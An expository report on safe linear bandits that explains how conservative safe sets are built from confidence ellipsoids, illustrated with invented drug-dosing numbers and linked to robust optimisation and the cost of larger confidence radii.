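# Conservative safe sets from confidence ellipsoids: how they are built and what a larger ellipsoid costs

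## Choosing safe actions when the constraint is only estimated

A safe linear bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under a limit that the chooser has to learn. In each round a learner, usually an algorithm, picks an action, collects a reward and incurs a cost. The cost must stay at or below a threshold from the first round to the last, yet at the start the learner does not know how costly most actions are. (The word "bandit" comes from slot machines and stands for problems in which the only way to find out about an option is to try it.)

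A common approach is to estimate the rule that determines whether an action is safe, draw a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true rule, and allow only actions that would be safe under every rule in the region. These actions form a conservative safe set. The region is normally an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse.

Drug dosing is a standard example. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) treats a drug's efficacy as the reward and its toxicity as the cost, which must not cross a threshold. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) is motivated by power grids, where an operator who steers demand through prices must stay within the grid's operating limits without knowing in advance how customers will respond. To illustrate the dosing case, suppose each patient in a trial receives a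 dose x₁ of drug one and x₂ of drug two, and the doses together may not exceed one unit. The numbers below are invented.

### The setting

An action is a vector x, here the pair (x₁, x₂) and in general a list of d numbers, which the learner takes from a known action set. Two further vectors describe the world, and the learner knows neither. The reward vector θ fixes the expected reward θᵀx, which for two drugs is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The constraint vector a fixes the expected cost aᵀx in the same way. After playing xₜ in round t, the learner sees a noisy reading of the reward θᵀxₜ and a noisy reading of the cost aᵀxₜ. It does know the limit b, and it must ensure that

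aᵀxₜ ≤ b in every round t = 1, …, T.

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) traces this formulation to Moradipari and colleagues (2021). Some problems have several limits, each with its own constraint vector, but one limit is enough to explain the method.

The model only has to be linear in the entries of x, which can be raw doses or other features of the action, such as the square of a dose or a dose multiplied by a measure of the patient's kidney function.

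The limit applies to the mean cost, not to each noisy reading (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026, *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*). If the reading is 1 when a patient suffers a severe side effect and 0 otherwise, aᵀx is the probability of that side effect and b is the highest probability allowed. The constraint must hold in every round, so one toxic dose violates it even after a long run of mild doses. Because the readings are noisy, a learner can at best guarantee with high probability, say 99 per cent, that all its actions stay within the limit.

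The feasible set contains every x in the action set that satisfies the true constraint aᵀx ≤ b. The learner cannot compute this set because a is unknown. In the trial, let the true toxicities per unit be a = (0.5, 0.7) and the limit b = 0.4. A patient can tolerate 0.8 units of drug one alone, about 0.57 units of drug two alone, or a mixture in between. If the drugs are equally effective, with θ = (0.6, 0.6), the best feasible action x\* is 0.8 units of drug one, for an expected reward of 0.48.

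Regret measures performance. It is the total reward lost against always playing the best feasible action:

R_T = ∑ₜ θᵀ(x\* − xₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T.

A learner that gives every patient a zero dose is safe, but its regret is 0.48 per patient. A full unit of drug two yields a reward of 0.6, which is 0.12 more than the best feasible action, so the regret for that round is −0.12 even though the toxicity is 0.7 and the limit is 0.4. Low regret therefore does not show that a learner is safe. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) count negative regret in a round as zero and track constraint violations separately.

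The best feasible action in the example uses up the whole toxicity allowance, and this is typical. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that if an action has a positive reward and can be scaled up slightly without leaving the feasible set, the scaled-up action has a higher reward, so the original was not the best. Either the edge of the action set or the constraint itself must therefore prevent the best action from being scaled up. When it is the constraint, the learner has to work right next to the limit, where a small error in the estimated constraint does the most harm.

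### From noisy readings to an ellipsoid

The learner estimates a by regularised least squares. It looks for the vector that best reproduces the cost readings so far, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors, and adds a penalty λ times the squared length of the vector. Without the penalty the problem has no unique answer until the past actions cover every direction. With zₛ for the cost reading in round s, the solution is

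â = V⁻¹ ∑ₛ xₛzₛ, where V = λI + ∑ₛ xₛxₛᵀ.

V is the (regularised) Gram matrix of the past actions. It sums their outer products, so it measures how much the learner has tried in each direction. V is not computed from the cost readings, so the same matrix can be used to estimate θ from the reward readings.

The confidence ellipsoid contains every parameter vector close enough to the estimate, with V as the yardstick for closeness:

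all a′ with (a′ − â)ᵀ V (a′ − â) ≤ β².

A larger radius β makes the ellipsoid more likely to contain the true a, but it also leaves more candidate vectors to guard against. In their textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe these conflicting goals for any confidence set, which should contain the true parameter with high probability and be as small as possible.

With two drugs, the confidence ellipsoid is an ellipse in a plane, with the toxicity of drug one on the horizontal axis and that of drug two on the vertical axis. Each point in the plane is a candidate for a. Suppose the trial has treated 396 patients with half a unit of drug one and 12 with half a unit of drug two. Each dose adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the matching diagonal entry of V, so with λ = 1 the entries are 100 and 4. A candidate that differs from the estimate only in the toxicity of drug one, by s, is inside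 the ellipse if 100s² ≤ β², so s can be at most β/10. For drug two the condition is 4s² ≤ β², so s can be at most β/2. The ellipse is therefore five times as tall as it is wide. In general, its axes point along the eigenvectors of V, and each half-axis has length β divided by the square root of the eigenvalue, so the ellipse is long in directions the learner has hardly tried, where the eigenvalues are small.

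The long axis of the ellipse can be diagonal instead of lining up with one drug. If every patient had received the two drugs in equal parts, the data would give a precise estimate of the mixture's toxicity but would not show how much each drug contributed. The ellipse would be thin in the direction where both toxicities rise together and long in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Treating more patients with the same mixture would not shorten the long axis.

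Proving that the ellipsoid contains the true vector is hard because the learner chooses its own data. If drug two happens to look bad in its first few patients, the learner avoids it, and the unlucky estimate stays uncorrected. The usual confidence regions for a fixed experiment do not allow for this, and *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) points out that several earlier papers got this wrong. It proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ the user picks, the ellipsoid contains the true vector in every round, however the actions depend on past readings. A learner that must be safe in every round needs a guarantee that covers all rounds at once, because a region that is probably right in any single round could still be wrong in one of them.

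### Why the estimate alone is unsafe

A learner that ignores the ellipse and treats â as if it were a can choose an unsafe dose. Suppose the readings above gave â = (0.5, 0.4), where the estimated toxicity is correct for drug one but 0.3 too low for drug two. Under this estimate, a full unit of drug two has a toxicity of 0.4, exactly the limit, while a full unit of drug one has a toxicity of 0.5. The drugs look equally effective, so the learner gives the next patient a full unit of drug two, which has a true toxicity of 0.7.

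Maximising reward under an estimated constraint compounds the effect of noise, because the learner tends to choose actions whose constraint value it has underestimated. These actions appear to leave room for more reward. The largest errors, and so the most misleading underestimates, occur in directions the learner has rarely tried. The penalty λ makes this slightly worse by pulling the estimate towards zero, which makes a drug look less toxic than it is. Even without noise, the 12 patients on drug two would have led to an estimate of 0.525 instead of 0.7.

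More data shrinks the errors, but an action exactly on the estimated limit still exceeds the true limit whenever its constraint value is underestimated, even slightly. With roughly symmetric errors, this happens about half the time. Randomising the estimates does not solve the problem either. Gangrade and Saligrama, whose algorithms add noise to the estimates, note that the best action under the perturbed values may be unsafe, so the algorithms need a further step to correct it.

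Unlike the estimate, the ellipse shows that the full unit might be unsafe. With β = 1, it includes toxicities for drug two of up to 0.9, well above the true value of 0.7. A learner that required safety at every point of the ellipse would not have given the full unit.

### What the learner must know before the first round

In the first round the learner has no readings, so handling data cautiously cannot keep it safe. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for this reason. The action need not be a good one, and they suggest thinking of it as a company's current strategy, which is known to be acceptable and which the learner hopes to improve on. In the trial it could be half a unit of drug one, if earlier studies had shown that dose to be tolerable.

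The safe action should also leave some slack below the limit, called the safety margin. Repeating one action gives information in only one direction, so the learner has to move away from it to learn about the others. Half a unit of drug one has a cost of 0.25, which leaves a margin of 0.15. If the learner also knows that the constraint vector has length at most 1, then moving the action a distance of 0.15 can raise the cost by at most 0.15, so it can safely try changes up to that size in any direction. With no margin, an untried change could break the limit at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a known baseline with positive slack as standard practice, and add that the learner doesn't need to know the size of the slack because it can estimate a lower bound from the cost readings.

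A bound on the parameters can replace an explicit safe action. Amani and colleagues assume that the unknown vector has length at most S. In this report's notation, the cost of x is then at most S times its length, so every action of length b/S or less is safe. With S = 1 and b = 0.4, the trial could begin with up to 0.4 units of either drug. This works only if such small actions are available, so a hospital that must choose from a fixed set of full treatments would need to know that one of them is safe.

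Dragazis and Pacchiano state that their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of a safe action, although such knowledge is described as "absolutely necessary" in the earlier paper, which Pacchiano also co-wrote. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because their model already includes a safe action: a zero dose has zero cost and the threshold is positive. But a zero dose produces no information, and the algorithm discards such rounds from its estimates. It starts from an interval of small positive doses, which it computes from known bounds on the parameters, the patient data and the noise. Only a learner that may sometimes break the limit, with violations growing more slowly than the number of rounds, can do without any such prior knowledge.

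### Where the idea comes from

The method combines two older ideas. It follows the rule from robust optimisation that a constraint should hold for every parameter value in a chosen uncertainty set. For that set, it uses a statistical confidence region around a least-squares estimate.

Bandit researchers first used confidence ellipsoids to choose actions optimistically, in problems with no unknown constraint. The learner picks the action whose reward would be highest under the most favourable parameter in the ellipsoid, so it tends to try actions it knows little about. Lattimore and Szepesvári date stochastic linear bandits to Abe and Long in 1999, and algorithms based on confidence ellipsoids to a handful of papers between 2008 and 2011, including the one by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

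Amani and colleagues in 2019 kept the optimism for the objective and added pessimism for the constraint. Unlike in the setting above, a single unknown vector governs both the objective and the constraint, and the learner gets no measurements of the constraint value. Their algorithm first plays random actions from the small set that the bound S guarantees to be safe, then chooses from the actions that are safe for every vector in the ellipsoid. Moradipari and colleagues gave the constraint its own vector and noisy measurements, and Pacchiano and colleagues allowed the available actions to change from round to round.

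Zhang and colleagues sort the classical algorithms for the problem into two families. One is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, and the other uses Thompson sampling, in which the learner acts on randomly perturbed estimates. The conservative safe set appears in both. The Thompson sampling algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues draws its reward vector at random, but Gangrade and Saligrama observe that it still picks its action under the same deterministic constraint, which comes from a confidence set for *a*.

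## From the ellipsoid to the conservative safe set

An action x belongs to the conservative safe set if its cost stays within the limit for every vector in the confidence ellipsoid:

vᵀx ≤ b for every v with (v − â)ᵀV(v − â) ≤ β².

The ellipsoid contains infinitely many vectors, and each one imposes its own constraint, so a learner cannot check them one by one. It only needs to check the vector that gives x the highest constraint value, because if x is safe under that vector, it is safe under all the others. For an ellipsoid, the learner can find that vector with a short calculation.

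### The worst case for a given action

Each v in the ellipsoid can be written as â + e, where e is the error in the estimate if v is the true vector. The cost of x is then âᵀx + eᵀx. Only the second term depends on v, so the worst case is the e that maximizes eᵀx subject to eᵀVe ≤ β².

Let V^½ be the symmetric matrix that gives V when multiplied by itself, and V^−½ its inverse. The two cancel, so

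eᵀx = (V^½e)ᵀ(V^−½x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The first vector here has length √(eᵀVe), which is at most β. The second has length

w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

the width of the action x. So eᵀx is at most β·w(x), and no vector in the ellipsoid gives x a cost above âᵀx + β·w(x).

One vector reaches this bound. Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when the two vectors point the same way, so the worst e is a multiple of V⁻¹x. Stretching it to the surface of the ellipsoid gives

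v\* = â + βV⁻¹x / w(x),

and multiplying by x confirms that the cost under v\* is âᵀx + β·w(x). The infinite list of constraints therefore reduces to one inequality:

âᵀx + β·w(x) ≤ b.

Because v\* is itself in the ellipsoid, nothing is lost in the reduction. The inequality admits exactly the same actions as the infinite list.

The left-hand side is the estimated cost plus an allowance for error. The allowance grows with the radius β and with the width, which is smaller for actions in better-tested directions. The estimated cost and the allowance both double when the dose doubles. If V is diagonal, the formula for v\* implies that the worst-case error in the toxicity of drug i is proportional to xᵢ divided by the i-th diagonal entry of V, so most of the error falls on drugs that the action uses heavily and the learner has rarely tried.

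### Why the set is safe, and its optimistic counterpart

If the ellipsoid contains the true constraint vector a, the conservative safe set is an inner approximation of the feasible set, meaning that it lies entirely inside the feasible set. Any x in the conservative safe set satisfies vᵀx ≤ b for every v in the ellipsoid, including a, so aᵀx ≤ b and x is safe.

The argument holds however the learner picks an action from the set. Even if the learner searches for the highest reward, which favours actions whose costs are underestimated, the action it picks is still safe. If the ellipsoids contain a in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's actions are safe in every round with at least that probability.

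The true probability of staying safe can be higher, because an ellipsoid that does not contain a does not always lead to a violation. For example, if both drugs are less toxic than every vector in the ellipsoid implies, any dose the learner allows is still safe.

Changing one sign produces a second set. The smallest cost of x over the ellipsoid is âᵀx − β·w(x), by the same calculation with e reversed. The outer set contains the actions for which this smallest cost is within the limit:

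âᵀx − β·w(x) ≤ b.

The outer set contains the actions that are safe under at least one vector in the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains a, the outer set includes every feasible action, because each is safe under a. The feasible set therefore lies between the conservative safe set and the outer set. The learner can be confident that actions in the conservative safe set are safe and that actions outside the outer set are unsafe, but it cannot yet classify the actions in between.

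The outer set is useful even to a learner that must never break the limit. The algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues finds the most promising action in the outer set, keeps its direction, and scales it down until the action is certain to be safe.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two drugs, and we measure toxicity as a share of what a patient can tolerate, so b = 1. Let the estimate be â = (1, 0.5), and let V be diagonal with entries 100 and 25. We use β = 2 here; in practice, the noise, the number of dimensions and the required confidence determine β.

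One unit of drug one has width √(1/100) = 0.1, and one unit of drug two has width √(1/25) = 0.2. With β = 2, the allowances are 0.2 and 0.4 per unit. The learner must therefore treat the toxicities of drugs one and two as 1.2 and 0.9 per unit, which permits 1/1.2 = 0.833 units of drug one alone or 1/0.9 = 1.111 units of drug two alone.

Let the true toxicities be a = (1.1, 0.6). The ellipse contains this vector, since 100 × 0.1² + 25 × 0.1² = 1.25, which is below β² = 4. The table gives the largest dose that each set permits. The last column shows the amount of each drug when the two are mixed equally.

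| Set | Drug one alone | Drug two alone | Equal mixture, amount of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative safe set | 0.833 | 1.111 | 0.514 |
| Feasible set | 0.909 | 1.667 | 0.588 |
| Actions safe under the estimate alone | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.667 |
| Outer set | 1.250 | 10.000 | 0.950 |

The learner can use 92 per cent of the feasible range of drug one but 67 per cent of the range of drug two, which it has tested less. If it used the estimate alone, it could give two units of drug two, a dose with a true toxicity of 1.2. The outer set extends to ten units of drug two because the most favourable vector in the ellipse gives that drug a toxicity of 0.1 per unit.

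A mixture of one unit of each drug has width √(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.224, so its allowance is 0.447, which is less than the sum of the separate allowances, 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. It is smaller because the ellipse contains a vector with toxicity 1.2 for drug one and another with toxicity 0.9 for drug two, but none with both. The worst vector for the mixture is about (1.089, 0.858).

### The same inequality in robust optimisation

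The inequality predates safe bandits. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) use the term "robust counterpart" for a problem whose constraints must hold for every value in an uncertainty set. When the constraint is linear and the uncertainty set is a confidence ellipsoid, the robust counterpart allows exactly the actions in the conservative safe set.

They had engineering in mind, where even a small violation can be disastrous. One of their examples is a cantilever arm made of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. A different force, only a tenth as large, can make the arm's compliance (a measure of how much it gives way) more than 3,000 times higher. A robust design that allows for all such small forces is only 0.24 per cent more compliant under the main load, though in other problems robustness reduces performance more.

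For a linear constraint with random coefficients, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski start from a rule like the engineer's "three sigma", which requires the constraint to hold even if its value is worse than the mean by a fixed number of standard deviations. They show that this requirement is exactly the robust counterpart over an ellipsoid centred on the mean coefficients and shaped by their covariance matrix. If â is the mean, V⁻¹ is the covariance matrix and β is the number of standard deviations, the requirement becomes âᵀx + β·w(x) ≤ b.

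The guarantee in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* is different because it does not require the ellipsoid to contain the true data. They consider a portfolio of shares whose returns each take one of two extreme values with equal probability. With a radius of 6 and more than 36 shares, the ellipsoid contains none of the possible return vectors. Yet for any fixed portfolio, the chance of a return below the calculated bound is less than one in ten million.

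A bandit learner chooses x after observing the readings that produced â, so it could pick an action for which a bound proved only for a fixed x fails. The bound aᵀx ≤ âᵀx + β·w(x) must therefore hold for all x at once. This requires the ellipsoid to contain a, because if a lies outside, the true cost exceeds the bound in some direction x.

### A curved boundary

The true constraint has a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is the line aᵀx = b. Every vector v in the ellipsoid defines its own flat boundary, and the conservative safe set is the region on the safe side of all of them. Its edge is curved because the worst vector changes with the direction of the action. In the example, the worst vector moves from (1.2, 0.5) for drug one alone, through (1.089, 0.858) for the equal mixture, to (1, 0.9) for drug two alone. The edge bulges outwards between its end points, so it allows 0.514 units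 of each drug in the mixture, compared with 0.476 on a straight line joining those points.

The conservative safe set is convex whenever the action set is, because its actions must lie on the safe side of every flat boundary. Any mixture of two allowed actions is then also allowed. The outer set lacks this property because an action only has to be on the safe side of one boundary. In the example, it includes both 1.25 units of drug one and 10 units of drug two, but not the treatment halfway between them, whose cost is above 1.12 even under the most favourable vector.

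The edges of the conservative safe set and the outer set satisfy the same quadratic equation, (b − âᵀx)² = β²xᵀV⁻¹x. In the example this equation describes a hyperbola, with one branch bounding the conservative safe set and the other bounding the outer set. The estimated boundary âᵀx = b runs between them. Early in learning, the ellipsoid may still contain the zero vector in its interior. The equation then describes an ellipse, so the conservative safe set is bounded in every direction. The outer set excludes nothing, because every action is safe if a is zero.

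To compute with the set, it helps to write the inequality as

‖βV^−½x‖ ≤ b − âᵀx,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. This is a second-order cone constraint: the length of one expression that is linear in x must not exceed another. (The name comes from the cone formed by all points (y, r) with ‖y‖ ≤ r.) Standard solvers handle such constraints, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski put the effort at about that of a linear program of similar size.

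Gangrade and Saligrama are more concerned about this, since a bandit algorithm has to solve a new problem as its data change. They also point out that the ratio between the largest and smallest stretching factors of V^−½ grows like the fourth root of the number of rounds. This bad conditioning slows the solver further. Their algorithms use randomly perturbed estimates and impose only linear constraints.

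### Several limits at once

A treatment may have separate limits for harm to the liver and harm to the kidneys. Each limit bᵢ comes with its own unknown vector aᵢ, its own readings and its own estimate, but all of them share the matrix V. An allowed action must satisfy

âᵢᵀx + β·w(x) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

so the conservative safe set is the overlap of m curved regions.

Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, build the set this way, allowing each ellipsoid a failure probability of δ/m so that all m ellipsoids contain their true vectors with probability at least 1 − δ. This increases the radius only slightly, because the radius depends on m through a logarithm. Their algorithm first takes random actions close to a known safe one, then computes the set once and runs gradient descent inside it. Whenever a step leaves the set,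 the algorithm moves to the nearest point in it, which is well defined because the set is convex.

Checking each constraint separately ignores any link between them. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two constraints, each containing one unknown coefficient between 0.5 and 1.5. The two coefficients add up to 2, so they can't both be low. For each possible pair, some action satisfies both constraints, but no single action is safe for all pairs, because it would have to satisfy each constraint when that constraint's coefficient is 0.5.

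The problem disappears if each constraint has its own uncertainty set, with no such links. For a bounded convex action set and a known objective, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that the best guaranteed value then equals the best value under the least favourable vector. If the two drugs in the worked example are equally effective, the best treatment in the conservative safe set is 1.111 units of drug two. A learner that knew the toxicities were (1, 0.9) would choose the same dose, so the whole loss here comes from planning for an unfavourable vector, and none from having to satisfy all the vectors at once.

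### A safe set before the first reading

The construction works for any region that contains the constraint vector. The starting rule from the first section, S‖x‖ ≤ b, is the case where the region is a ball of radius S around zero and the worst vector points in the same direction as x.

The model of Amani and colleagues needs a slightly more general version. Its single unknown vector μ gives an action the cost μᵀBx, for a known matrix B. With Bx in place of x, the same argument gives the starting set of their algorithm, Safe-LUCB:

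‖Bx‖ ≤ b/S.

(The paper's symbol for the limit is c.) If B doubles the second entry of x and leaves the first unchanged, the starting set is an ellipse that allows half as much of drug two as of drug one. Once the algorithm switches to the ellipsoid, the condition becomes μ̂ᵀBx + β·w(Bx) ≤ b, where μ̂ is the estimate of μ.

The ellipsoid would be a poor replacement for the norm bound in the first round. With no data, the estimate is zero and V = λI, so the usual inequality reduces to ‖x‖ ≤ b√λ/β. Amani and colleagues set the radius β to √λ·S plus a noise term, which makes this ball smaller than the one of radius b/S. The algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues uses both sets, accepting an action if it lies in the conservative safe set or has length at most b/S.

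### Boxes and polytopes around the ellipsoid

To avoid cone constraints, a learner can enclose the ellipsoid in a shape with flat sides. The larger shape contains a whenever the ellipsoid does, so the guarantee still holds. But the learner must also guard against the extra vectors in that shape, which can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

The simplest choice is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the worked example, the smallest such box allows toxicities from 0.8 to 1.2 for drug one and from 0.1 to 0.9 for drug two. Since doses cannot be negative, the worst corner is always (1.2, 0.9), and the safe set is given by one linear constraint:

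1.2x₁ + 0.9x₂ ≤ 1.

The box's safe set has a straight boundary joining the end points of the curved edge. The largest safe dose of either drug alone stays the same, but the largest safe equal mixture falls from 0.514 to 0.476 units of each, because the box includes the case where both toxicities are at their maximum and the ellipse excludes it.

The loss from using the box instead of the ellipsoid grows with the number of dimensions. If V is diagonal, the box's total allowance is the sum of the separate allowances, while the ellipsoid's is the square root of the sum of their squares. When all d allowances are equal, the box's total is √d times as large, so a treatment spread evenly over 100 drugs would need ten times the allowance.

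Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call the box too conservative to be of real interest in their portfolio problem. With the box, the investor puts all the money into the share with the best worst-case return. In their example with 150 shares, where the more promising shares are also riskier, that is the safest share, which also has the lowest expected return. With an ellipsoid of radius 1.5, the investor splits the money equally among all 150 shares, because independent returns are unlikely to be bad together. That portfolio never lost money in 3,600 simulations. This ellipsoid does not cover the box, so part of its advantage comes from ignoring some very unlikely outcomes.

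A box does even worse if the ellipse is tilted. Suppose V has eigenvalue 100 in the direction where both toxicities rise together and 4 in the direction where one rises as the other falls, as could happen after a trial that mostly used equal mixtures. A dose of one unit of each drug then has a width of only 0.141, because the data determine the mixture's toxicity well. An upright box keeps only the uncertainty about each drug separately, which increases the width to 0.721. Aligning the box with the ellipse's axes avoids most of this increase.

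Amani and colleagues use a different polytope in their simulations, defined by

‖V^½(v − â)‖₁ ≤ β√d,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In two dimensions it is a diamond around the ellipse, and in d dimensions it has only 2d corners. Checking safety at the corners takes 2d linear constraints. In the worked example, the diamond permits 0.780 units of drug one alone, 0.938 of drug two alone, and 0.484 of each in the equal mixture. It is slightly better than the box for the mixture and worse for the single drugs.

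They use the diamond to make the search for the best action tractable. For the constraint itself, they keep the cone and multiply β by √d, which gives an ellipse large enough to contain the diamond. This is also safe, but it lowers the equal mixture further, to 0.469 units of each drug.

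## What determines the size of the ellipsoid

The examples so far used β = 1 and β = 2 for convenience. A learner that must be safe needs a radius with a proof behind it, and most safe bandit algorithms take theirs from the 2011 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. In the form that Amani and colleagues use in round t, it is

β = R√(d·log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S.

With this radius, the ellipsoid contains the true vector in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

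As before, d is the number of dimensions, λ the penalty in the least-squares estimate, δ the permitted probability of failure and S an upper bound on the length of the constraint vector. L is an upper bound on the length of any action. R measures the noise. The noise ε in each reading must be R-sub-Gaussian, which means that, given everything that happened before, the mean of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every number s. Zero-mean noise meets this condition if it is Gaussian with standard deviation R or confined to an interval of length 2R. For the 0-or-1 readings of severe side effects, the noise lies in an interval of length 1, so R = ½ is large enough.

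### Why the bound holds in every round

The estimate misses the true vector for two reasons, noise and the penalty. Write εₛ for the noise in round s and N = ∑ₛ εₛxₛ for the accumulated noise. Putting zₛ = aᵀxₛ + εₛ into the formula for the estimate gives

â − a = V⁻¹(N − λa).

The term λa comes from the pull towards zero. Every eigenvalue of V is at least λ, so this term adds at most √λ times the length of a to the distance that defines the ellipsoid. The length of a is at most S, which gives the second part of β, √λ·S. The first part must bound the noise term, √(NᵀV⁻¹N).

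Wu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares*, lays out the proof in a way that shows where each guarantee comes from. Fix a direction u and follow the quantity

M(u) = exp(uᵀN/R − ½∑ₛ(uᵀxₛ)²).

M(u) starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by a new factor. By the definition of R, this factor has a mean of at most 1 given the past, however the learner picked the action, provided it picked before the new noise arrived. M(u) is therefore a supermartingale, like the wealth of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. By Ville's inequality, such a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so the bound covers all rounds at once.

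One direction isn't enough, because the noise could pile up in any of them. The proof therefore averages M(u) over all u with Gaussian weights. The average is again the wealth from a game of the same kind, and the integral has a closed form:

√(λᵈ/det V) · exp(NᵀV⁻¹N/(2R²)).

With probability at least 1 − δ this stays below 1/δ forever. Solving for √(NᵀV⁻¹N) and adding the penalty term gives

β = R√(log(det V/λᵈ) + 2·log(1/δ)) + √λ·S.

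This is the determinant form of the radius, which is tighter than the formula at the start of the section. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, trace the averaging trick to Robbins and Siegmund in 1970. They use a slightly different argument to cover all rounds. They prove that the bound fails with probability at most δ in a round that the data may select, then apply this result to the first round in which the bound fails. The probability that any such round exists is therefore at most δ.

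The argument breaks easily, for example when the learner gives old readings less weight because patients' reactions to a drug drift over the years. A widely used extension of the 2011 bound to this case has a radius that levels off, but Wu shows that it is false. In a one-dimensional example with Gaussian noise, the error eventually exceeds the claimed radius with probability 1, because new noise keeps arriving as old noise fades. The flaw is in the averaging step, where reweighting the data changes the Gaussian weights from one round to the next, so there is no single game to which Ville's inequality could apply.

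The claimed radius is still correct for any one round fixed in advance, so a safe learner that relied on it would have had a guarantee for each round but not for the trial as a whole. To cover all rounds, Wu divides δ among them, giving round t the share δ/(2t(1 + log t)²). In one dimension with R = L = λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a weight that falls by 10 per cent per round, the uncorrected radius levels off at 2.80, while the corrected one is 5.59 in round 1,000 and still rising.

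### The price of each demand

The determinant form depends on the actions the learner has actually taken. Adding an action x multiplies det V by 1 + w(x)², so the radius grows noticeably after an action in a poorly tested direction and hardly at all after a familiar one. For a given number of actions of length L, the determinant is largest when they are spread evenly over all directions. Then

β = R√(d·log(1 + (t − 1)L²/(λd)) + 2·log(1/δ)) + √λ·S,

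which the learner can compute before it has any data. The formula at the start of the section is looser again (for two or more dimensions), because it multiplies log(1/δ) by d instead of 2 and does not divide the number of rounds by d.

The table shows both data-free versions for d = 10, t = 1,000, R = L = λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05, and then the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Setting | Simple formula | Evenly spread actions |
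|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.95 | 8.22 |
| δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05 | 12.75 | 8.74 |
| 100 constraints instead of one | 13.05 | 8.83 |
| 20 dimensions instead of 10 | 15.07 | 10.20 |
| S = 10 instead of 1 | 19.95 | 17.22 |
| R = 2 instead of 1 | 20.90 | 15.44 |

Cutting the probability of failure by a factor of fifty enlarges the radius by only 16 per cent under the simple formula and 6 per cent under the tighter one. Adding constraints has a similarly small effect, because replacing δ by δ/m, as Chaudhary and Kalathil do, also changes only the logarithm. Dividing δ this way is valid even if the readings for liver and kidney damage are correlated, since the probability that at least one ellipsoid fails to contain its vector is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound).

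Poor knowledge of the noise or of the length of the constraint vector enlarges the ellipsoid much more. Doubling R doubles the whole noise term. A loose S adds directly to the radius, although the learner can reduce this effect with a smaller penalty λ. With S = 10, lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 reduces the radius given by the simple formula from 19.95 to 13.04. But a smaller λ also makes V smaller in directions the learner has not tried. A unit action in such a direction has width 1/√λ, which rises from 1 to 10, so its allowance for error rises from about 20 to about 130.

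The radius β also grows with time. From round 1,000 to round 1,000,000, the evenly spread version rises from 8.22 to 12.01. The ellipsoid still shrinks, because its half-axes are β divided by the square roots of the eigenvalues of V, and those square roots grow faster than β. Over the same rounds, the half-axes fall from 0.82 to 0.04.

If the learner repeated a single unit action for the first 999 rounds of the baseline case, the determinant form would give a radius of only 4.59. The smaller radius would help little, because the ellipsoid would still extend 4.59 from the estimate in the nine directions perpendicular to that action.

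For the dosing trial with 396 patients on drug one and 12 on drug two, V has diagonal entries 100 and 4. With R = ½, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the determinant form gives β = 2.73, and the simple formula with L = 1 gives 3.12. Both are well above the value of 1 used to illustrate that trial. If the estimate is (0.5, 0.4) and the limit is 0.4, a radius of 2.73 permits 0.52 units of drug one alone but only 0.23 of drug two alone. The starting rule, which uses only the bound S, permits 0.4 units of either. Twelve patients are too few for the ellipsoid to improve on that rule for drug two, so it is useful to keep both tests, as Hutchinson and colleagues do.

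### One action, all actions, all rounds

An upper bound on the toxicity of a single dose needs a much smaller allowance. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, earlier patients' doses followed a fixed plan, and there is no penalty term. The error in the estimated toxicity of a dose x, divided by the width w(x), then follows a standard normal distribution. It exceeds 1.645 with probability 5 per cent, so âᵀx + 1.645·w(x) is a valid 95 per cent upper bound for that dose.

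A bandit learner can't use 1.645, because it picks x after looking at the data. The largest ratio of error to width over all directions is the distance from the estimate to the true parameter in the ellipsoid's norm, and its square follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The probability that the estimate understates the cost in some direction by more than 1.645 widths is therefore 26 per cent in two dimensions and 99 per cent in ten. In its search for reward, the learner tends to pick these underestimated actions.

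In 1953, Henry Scheffé solved the same problem for experimenters who measure several groups and decide which differences to report only after seeing the results. His intervals hold for every linear combination of the coefficients at once, so they remain valid however the experimenter chooses. When the noise level is known, the interval for the cost of x runs from âᵀx − β·w(x) to âᵀx + β·w(x), where β is the standard deviation of the noise times the square root of the chi-squared quantile. These endpoints are the smallest and largest costs of x over a confidence ellipsoid of radius β.

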